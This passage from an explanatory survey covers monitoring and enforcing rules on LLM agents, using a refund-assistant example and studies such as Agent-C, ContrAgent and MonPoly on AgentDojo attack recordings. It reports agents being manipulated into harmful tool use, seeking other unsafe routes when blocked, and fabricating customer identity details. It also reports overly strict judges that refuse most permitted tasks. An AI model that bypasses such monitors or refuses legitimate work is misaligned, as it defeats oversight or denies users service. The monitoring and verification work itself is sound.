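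Another option is to allow less definite verdicts. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts, so that a component whose output is uncertain can't produce a definite refusal. A shop could send uncertain cases to a member of staff.

### Checking what a reply depends on

A reply can become wrong when the user corrects an earlier statement. Suppose a customer says a parcel came forty days ago, so the assistant treats the claim as late and offers a partial refund. The customer then finds the delivery note, which shows it came twenty days ago. The reason for the partial refund no longer holds, but the language model may keep offering it.

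*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this problem. A language model assigns each message to one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis or revising a claim. An ordinary program then updates a dependency map, which records what each claim depends on and whether the claim still stands.

To check a new reply, the program starts at the claim the reply makes and follows the links to everything that claim depends on. Let Dep\*(α) be the set of claims it reaches from claim α, including α itself, and let S be the set of claims that still stand. The reply is grounded if:

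Dep\*(α) ⊆ S

In the example, the offer of a partial refund depends on "the claim is late", which depends on "the parcel came forty days ago". The customer has withdrawn that date, so the check fails. He and colleagues prove that, for a given map, this check accepts exactly the replies whose recorded support still stands. Something first has to match each reply to the right claim, and a reply with no matching claim counts as ungrounded. A grounded reply can still be false, for instance if it depends on a customer's lie.

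The check doesn't call a language model, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the map. Finding every claim that depends on a withdrawn one took less than half a microsecond, even after 2,000 turns. Building the map takes far more computation. For one test text of about 6,000 tokens, GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to produce the updates, or about 16 for each token of text.

Most errors are also likely to enter through the map. In a 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4 assigned the operations with an F1 score of 0.91 when given full definitions and the current state of the map. It got every operation right in 63% of cases. When given only the names of the operations, the four models tested scored between 0.54 and 0.69. These models are old, and current ones may do better.

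He and colleagues mainly measured whether the map helps a language model answer questions, rather than how often it catches an ungrounded reply. One test presented a long list of facts, more than a third of which later changed. With the map, five language models answered 94–98% of simple questions about the current facts correctly, compared with 46–95% when they searched the text in the usual way. On questions that required several linked facts, they scored 64–74% with the map and 4–13% with the usual search. The map in this test came from the benchmark's own structured updates. When GPT-4o built it from the text instead, accuracy on shorter lists changed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

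The benefit was smaller in long, open-ended conversations, where GPT-4o built the map. When a question involved something a speaker had later revised, the average score rose from 0.202 without the map to 0.249 with it. When nothing relevant had changed, the scores were about the same (0.353 without, 0.347 with).

### Replaying recorded attacks

Monitors that read an agent's actions have been tested on a larger scale. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests an existing monitor, MonPoly, on recordings from AgentDojo and STAC, two collections that include attempts to make an agent use its tools in harmful ways.

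They wrote five rules, each of which requires an approval before a particular kind of risky action. The actions are deleting or cancelling something, turning off a protection, making a payment, sending data to someone else, and changing the settings of a device. For example, the rule for deletions is:

□∀a (*destructive*(a) → ◆*approved*(a))

The symbol ∀a means "for every *a*", and ◆ means "at some point up to now". The AgentDojo figures below are for a GPT-4o agent and include only successful attacks.

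| Recordings | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 71.8% | none in the collection |
| AgentDojo, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| AgentDojo, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |

The 29.3% comes from 123 harmless runs, so its 95% confidence interval is 22% to 38%. Even 22% would be too high for a shop that wanted to block conversations automatically. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using these general rules to select cases for human review.

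The false alarms are common because the recordings contain almost no approvals. In AgentDojo, the user writes a single message at the start and the agent then works alone, so the user can't approve a proposed action. The rule "no payment without an earlier approval" therefore flags every payment, as a keyword list would. By contrast, in 52.5% of recordings from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, users gave permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench doesn't label attacks, so it can't provide a detection rate.

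Kekatos and colleagues checked the STAC recordings with four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness. All four flagged the same 347 cases, so the automaton was not the source of the errors. The step that classified tools by keywords was less reliable. It initially counted some Slack tools as approvals because their names contained the approval keyword "ack". Correcting this and a similar mistake raised AgentDojo detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

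A more specific payment rule raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer attacks. The general rule flagged 79.2% of successful banking attacks and 44.0% of harmless banking runs. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a rule that flags a payment only if the recipient has not already appeared in the account data. The new rule flagged 70.0% of the attacks and 24.0% of the harmless runs. It depends on a trustworthy history, and outsiders can influence some of what an agent reads. A stricter version accepts a recipient only from the response to a lookup the agent made itself. This version resisted the manipulation the researchers tested and left both rates unchanged.

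A rule fired before the final harmful action in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and only at that action in another 17.7%. This suggests that a monitor that checks each action before it runs could have intervened in about 70% of them. But the recordings can't show how an agent would react to being blocked. It might try another route or ask the user for permission. The study also can't show how many harmless tasks would have failed with the monitor in place. And because the recordings have no timestamps, the researchers could test rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves.

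### Choosing a rule language

The rule about payment recipients needs more than a fixed automaton, because nobody can list every possible recipient in advance. For other refund assistant rules, the monitor would also have to track more than the order of events.

| Rule | What the language must handle | Suitable language |
|---|---|---|
| No payment before verification | The order of events | Linear temporal logic |
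| No payment on an account before verification of that account | Data such as account numbers | First-order temporal logic |
| No payment unless verification took place in the last 15 minutes | Data and time | Metric first-order temporal logic |
| Never more refunds than returned parcels | Counting with no upper limit | RML, or a temporal logic with counting |

MonPoly uses metric first-order temporal logic. Gatti and colleagues used the language RML for the factory chatbot. A monitor for rules about data has to store every account that the controller has verified, so its memory use can keep growing. A time limit helps because the monitor can delete each verification after 15 minutes.

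A limit measured in events is less reliable. Suppose a payment requires a verification within the last six events. If the shop stops sending routine database lookups to the monitor, fewer events come between the verification and the payment, and an old verification may appear recent enough.

Past-time rules work well for blocking an action because the monitor can decide them immediately. They can't directly require a confirmation after a payment, but if the shop sets a deadline, it can rewrite that requirement as a rule that no payment has gone more than three turns without a confirmation.

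### Predicting a violation

All these monitors react only when a rule has been broken or an action is about to break one. *ProbGuard*, which learns a Markov chain from recordings, also tries to warn earlier.

A developer chooses a set of true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of truth values is a state of the chain. Like TraceToChain, the tool estimates the transition probabilities by counting moves and adding 1 to each count, but it does this only for moves the developer has marked as possible. It gives all other moves a probability of zero.

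After each step, the tool identifies the current state and calculates the probability that the agent will remain safe from there. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the tool stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

The driving tests, which used simple frequencies without the added 1, need between 185 and 1,016 recordings to guarantee with 95% confidence that the calculated probability of staying safe is within 0.1 of the true one. The household tests, which kept the added 1, need between 530 and about 100,000. The experiments used 30 recordings per scenario, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. As with other Markov chains, the guarantee also doesn't cover errors from states that omit something important.

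The driving tests used the Apollo simulator, whose driving software contains no language model. The monitor gave a warning before the violation in all seven scenarios. With θ = 0.3, the warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. With θ = 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe drive. The extra warning time is worth little because the alarms did not distinguish unsafe drives from safe ones.

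In the household tests, GPT-4o mini controlled an agent in a simulated home. With θ = 0.9, adding a warning to the prompt reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, but the agent completed fewer tasks.

The same method could apply to design B of the refund assistant, although neither domain is a conversation. In the earlier figures, one conversation in 500 involves an impostor, the controller allows three attempts, and the language model asks again after 70% of impostors' attempts and 15% of owners' attempts. At the start of a conversation, the risk of paying an impostor is at most about one in 23,000. After two failed attempts it is about one in 2,400, because impostors are more likely to get that far. If the shop set its limit at one in 5,000, the monitor would warn the shop at this point. About 96% of the customers it warned about would be the real account owners, so the shop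 should respond with an extra check rather than a refusal.

The estimates would have to be very precise, because a risk of one in 2,400 is about 0.0004, and an error of 0.1 is roughly 240 times as large. The chain also needs a state for each number of failed attempts, or it would give the same risk throughout Identify.

AgentGuard updates its formal model, a Markov decision process, while the agent is in use. This could help a shop whose hosted language model changes without notice, because new conversations would gradually correct the old probabilities. But a statistical guarantee like the one above assumes that all the recordings come from one unchanging system. After a change, the estimates would mix the behaviour of the old and new language models until enough new conversations had accumulated. An attacker could also hold many harmless conversations to push the estimated risk below the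 true risk.

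## What happens to the task when forbidden steps are blocked?

Enforcement means blocking, replacing or redirecting a step that would break a rule. When a monitor blocks a payment to an unverified customer, the shop keeps its money, but a customer with a broken blender still has no refund. To judge enforcement, a developer has to measure both whether the assistant kept the rules and whether customers got the right result.

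The safe success rate combines the two. It is the share of tasks that the assistant completes correctly without breaking any rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write it as:

SSR = (1/n) Σ rᵢ(1 − vᵢ)

Here n is the number of tasks, rᵢ is 1 if task i ended with the right result and 0 otherwise, and vᵢ is 1 if the assistant broke a rule during task i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the refund assistant has ten conversations with no enforcement.

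| Conversations | What happened | Right result? | Rule kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The owner proved their identity and received a refund that was due | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | The owner received a refund that was due, with no identity check | Yes | No |
| 1 | An impostor received a refund, with no identity check | No | No |
| 1 | The assistant refused a valid claim from a verified owner | No | Yes |
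| 1 | The assistant refused an invalid claim from a verified owner | Yes | Yes |

Of the ten conversations, eight had the right result and seven kept the rule, but only six did both, so the safe success rate is 60%. An assistant that refused everyone would keep the rule in all ten but have a safe success rate of 20%, because refusal was the right result only for the impostor and the invalid claim.

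Suppose the controller blocks the three unverified payments. If the assistant then gives up each time, the safe success rate rises to 70% because the impostor gets nothing, but two owners no longer get their refunds. If the assistant instead verifies those two owners and pays them, the rate is 90%.

### Leaving a safe way out

Blocking can leave a conversation with no permitted next step, even when the assistant has broken no rule. Suppose the shop forbids the conversation from entering Human before Verified, because staff can see the customer's address. The controller already removes the option to repeat after the fifth visit to Identify. A customer who fails for the fifth time then can't be verified, try again or reach a member of staff.

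A developer can find such traps in advance by searching backwards through the pairs of conversation state and rule state that the model checker used. The search first removes every pair that breaks a rule. It then marks the remaining pairs that contain Human or End, since these are safe ways out. Next it marks every pair from which the controller can move to a marked pair without the customer's help, repeating this step until nothing changes. Any reachable pair left unmarked might trap a customer.

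In this example, the search marks Decide because it leads to Human, then marks Verified because it leads to Decide. It doesn't mark Identify, because the only permitted arrow out of it requires the customer to give the right passcode. The developer could add an arrow from Identify to End, with a message giving the shop's phone number. The search would then mark every reachable pair.

The way out also has to work in practice, so if it depends on staff who go home at six, the flow needs another one at night. Elkoussy and Perez (2026) warn in *AgentLTL* that stopping can do damage too, because a procedure that ends halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the assistant paid a refund and stopped before marking the order as refunded, it might pay the refund again in the next conversation, so the safe step at that point is to mark the order.

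### Reject, redirect or restrict

The mildest form of enforcement is to reject the forbidden step, tell the language model why, and ask for another. If the model requests a payment too early, the controller might return a message saying that the customer's identity is not on record and that the assistant should ask for the passcode. The model can then tailor its response to the customer, but it may propose the same payment again, so the developer has to decide what happens after several rejections.

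A controller can instead redirect the conversation to a fixed state. Every premature request to pay would then lead to Identify, whatever the language model returned next. A developer can prove properties of this transition, as of any other, but a customer who has lost their phone would be sent back to enter a passcode they can't receive.

The strongest form of blocking prevents the language model from generating tokens that cannot lead to a permitted action. In the Identify state, it could produce only "repeat" or "hand over". The model wastes no attempts on forbidden actions, but it has to pick a permitted action even when none suits the customer. This method also requires control over individual tokens, which companies that host language models don't fully provide.

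Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compared two ways for their system, Agent-C, to block a forbidden tool call. It can delete only the forbidden part and have the language model continue from there (token control), or discard the whole call and prompt the model again (rejection). With the small language model Qwen3-8B, neither method allowed any rule violations. On retail tasks, the safe success rate was 42.1% with token control and 36.5% with rejection. Rejection also discarded about 257 tokens per invocation, compared with 18 for token control.

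### From a rule to a permitted tool call

One of the retail rules in Agent-C's tests is that the agent must identify a customer before it looks at their order. A developer writes this in Agent-C's rule language as a "before" condition, and Agent-C translates it into logic. Slightly simplified, the result is:

∀t (details(t) → ∃t′ < t (lookup(t′) ∧ user(t′) = owner(t)))

In words, if the agent requests order details at step t, then it looked up a customer by email at some earlier step t′, and that customer owns the order. Agent-C reads the owner from the shop's database through a function that the developer supplies.

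In one task, a customer called Sofia Li gives an order number and asks to return a camera. Suppose the language model first proposes to fetch the order. Agent-C passes the rule, the calls made so far and the proposed call to Z3, a solver that determines whether any values can make a formula true. There is no earlier call that could satisfy the rule, so the formula is false whatever happens later, and Agent-C discards the proposed call. The model then proposes to look up Sofia's email address. The formula can still be true after that call, so Agent-C runs it. If the lookup returns the order's owner, a second request for the order details passes the check.

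Z3 looks for any continuation that would satisfy the rules, so Agent-C never runs a call that makes compliance impossible. This is similar to, but weaker than, checking that the conversation can end safely, because a logically possible continuation may need information that the customer doesn't have. If the language model keeps proposing forbidden calls, Agent-C runs a harmless call that records an error. If the language model ends the conversation before a required follow-up, such as a confirmation after a payment, Agent-C labels the ending as an error but can't force the follow-up. Its correctness theorem for whole conversations covers only those that end without such an error.

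### What Agent-C did to safe success

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing the customer. They also wrote 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. Their "utility" is the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking the rules. The table covers the ordinary tasks.

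| Language model and domain | Rules kept without Agent-C | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

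With Agent-C, every agent followed the rules in every task. The design more or less ensures this, so the safe success rates are more informative. They rose in all six rows and roughly doubled for Qwen3-32B, which had broken the most rules. Preventing violations is evidently much easier than completing tasks properly. For GPT-5 on airline tasks, Agent-C eliminated violations that had affected 28.7% of tasks, but safe success rose by only 4.8 percentage points, or about two tasks in 50.

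In the headline results, Agent-C raises GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100% and its utility from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figures include the adversarial tasks. The utility figures are higher than the task-weighted averages of the separate domain results, which are about 61% without Agent-C and 64% with it.

Perfect compliance didn't always give the highest safe success rate. AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks tool calls against hand-written rules, reached 38.7% with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, although the agent broke a rule in about a fifth of them. On the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the customer's forbidden goal 29.4% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. Agent-C's checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

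### Prompts, judges and contracts

Instead of using a solver or an automaton, a shop could write its rules in the prompt or ask a second language model to judge each call. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) compares these options. Its system, ContrAgent, expresses each rule as a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as keeping refunds within the authorised limit. If a refund exceeds the limit, ContrAgent's report therefore shows whether the agent or the policy service was at fault.

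In one example, the guarantee requires approval before any refund and limits the refund to $42. The agent has approval but proposes to refund $50, so ContrAgent rejects the call before any money moves. Each contract also specifies whether to block a violating call, redirect it to a safe alternative or pass the case to a person.

The main test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Some tasks ask for things the procedure permits and others for things it forbids.

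| How the rules were applied | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% | none |
| In the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| By a second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| By contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

The language model judge performed much like the assistant that refuses everyone. Prompting worked worse as procedures grew. On tasks with ten or more conditions, the prompted agent completed 18% of permitted tasks, while the agent with contracts completed all of them. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker language model, the contracts still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but completion of permitted tasks, which still depended on the model, fell from 90% to 68%. In the healthcare domain, even the stronger agent sometimes gave up after receiving a message that explained the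 block, although it could have tried again.

The benchmark is a favorable test for contracts because the researchers derived them from the same published procedures that define its tasks. A business with a vaguer policy would probably see weaker results. Two of the three authors also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

ContrAgent checks for conflicts between contracts by testing whether a single conversation could satisfy them all. This test would find a direct contradiction, such as one rule requiring a handover to staff and another forbidding it. It would miss the trap in Identify, because a conversation in which the customer enters the right passcode satisfies every rule.

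### One specification for scoring, blocking and training

Separate rules for testing, live enforcement and training may become inconsistent. AgentLTL, Elkoussy and Perez's rule language, uses one set for all three. Each rule has a weight, and an agent's score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total weight. An agent can therefore score high despite breaking an important rule. If the refund assistant had ten equally weighted rules and broke only the one about payment, it would score 0.9.

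During a run, AgentLTL checks each proposed tool call against the rules it can decide before the run ends. Elkoussy and Perez tested two ways of responding to violations on seven language models, using artificial arithmetic tasks with prescribed procedures. The lenient version blocks a call and issues a warning, but lets the call through if the model repeats it unchanged, so it can't guarantee that the rules are followed. It raised the average score for five models. The strict version ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Three models scored lowest under it, below their scores with no enforcement. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 with no enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with forced endings. An agent whose run has ended can't correct its mistake or carry out the remaining required steps.

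Warnings improved the procedure much more than the share of correct answers, which rose by an average of only 1.9 percentage points across the seven language models.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B with a reward based half on the rule score, a quarter on whether the answer was correct and a quarter on similarity to a correct sequence of calls. On two kinds of task left out of the training, the share of correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and the rule score rose from 0.63 to 0.80. Because correct answers also earned reward, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the rule score. In the refund shop, such training could reduce how often the controller's check interrupts a customer, but it could not replace the check, since a trained language model may still propose a forbidden payment.

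### Why one study found almost no safe successes

Sah and colleagues also used τ-bench, and their results seem to count against enforcement. Their blocker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. Dantas and colleagues call this the most consequential single-study finding in their survey and attribute it to agents searching for other unsafe routes after being blocked. They rate the certainty of the evidence as very low because nobody has replicated the figures.

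The study ran 2,970 simulated conversations with two small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The table compares the plain agent with one that had both a planning step and a blocker that was given the policy, so the original results don't show that blocking caused the low rate.

| Language model and domain | All successes, plain agent | Safe successes, plain agent | All successes, with blocking | Safe successes, with blocking |
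|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was close to zero without blocking, and blocking left it the same or slightly higher. Agents succeeded nearly as often in conversations where the blocker's rejections were the only problem (18.7%) as in those with no rejections or tool errors (21.3%).

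The rate was low mainly because agents filled in identifying details that the customer had not supplied. The researchers' audit found violations of this general kind in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations. The blocker had instructions to approve every search for a customer's identity, so it did not check for these violations. The 94% of forbidden proposals that it intercepted for the same model in retail can therefore hardly include most of them.

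Several other differences from Agent-C's tests could have contributed. In Sah and colleagues' study, the agent's own language model was prompted to do the blocking, whereas Agent-C uses a solver with access to the database. After three rejections in a row, the blocked agent's last proposal ran anyway, but this happened in only 28 conversations. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, simulated the customer. The agents were weaker than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, but size can't fully explain the result, because Qwen3-8B reached 11% to 12% safe success without a guard in Agent-C's tests.

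The two studies also counted different things as violations. Agent-C's published rule for viewing an order accepts any email address that belongs to the order's owner, without checking whether the customer supplied it. Some of Agent-C's safe successes might therefore have failed the stricter audit. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

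Xiao and colleagues show how much one rule can change the safe success rate. They checked recordings from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in which agents attempted each task four times. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, but never without breaking a rule. In nearly all its successful recordings, it broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule left out, it succeeded in all four attempts without breaking any other rule on 19% to 59% of tasks. A safe success rate therefore means little without the list of rules used to calculate it, and a shop may want to report violations of serious and trivial rules separately.

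In Sah and colleagues' study, the agents with a planner and blocker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain agent, though planning accounted for some of the increase. The researchers recommend checking in code that every identifier in a tool call already appears in the results of earlier calls. The refund controller could similarly store what each customer typed and reject any identity check that uses other details.

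### A clinical chatbot with and without a state machine

In all these tests, a program decided whether the agent had succeeded. In *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (2026), published in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, nurses instead judged a chatbot that the researchers had built for cancer patients who look after a long-term arm catheter at home.

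One study compared three versions of a chatbot, all based on the same GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on catheter care. The simplest used only the model. Another also retrieved passages from a hospital's educational material. The full version added 30 small state machines, with 130 states in total, which guided patients through yes-or-no questions such as whether their temperature was above 38°C. If the model was less than 80% confident about which state machine fitted a question, this version answered from the retrieved passages.

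Three nurses with at least ten years' experience read each version's responses to 43 questions, without being told which version was which. At least two of the three preferred the version with state machines for 34 questions. They also rated it highest on giving patients instructions they could act on, at 4.67 out of 5. But they gave it 3.33 for efficiency, compared with 4.00 for the simplest version. One nurse described a long exchange that ended with only contact details. Another noticed that when a patient answered "no" to a question about a symptom, the chatbot immediately told them to contact the hospital, and she wondered why the patient wouldn't have called in the first place. The refund assistant would have the same fault if it asked for a passcode five times and then transferred every customer to staff.

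The preference for state machines, 34 out of 43, is weaker evidence than it appears. The state machines' responses were longer and ran over several turns, so the nurses could probably tell the versions apart. The retrieval version was a weak comparison because it averaged only 1.67 for accuracy, possibly because the educational material was too brief. All the questions came from a single cancer centre. No patients took part, and nobody counted how often each version departed from the clinical protocol, so the study can't show whether the state machines raised the safe success rate.
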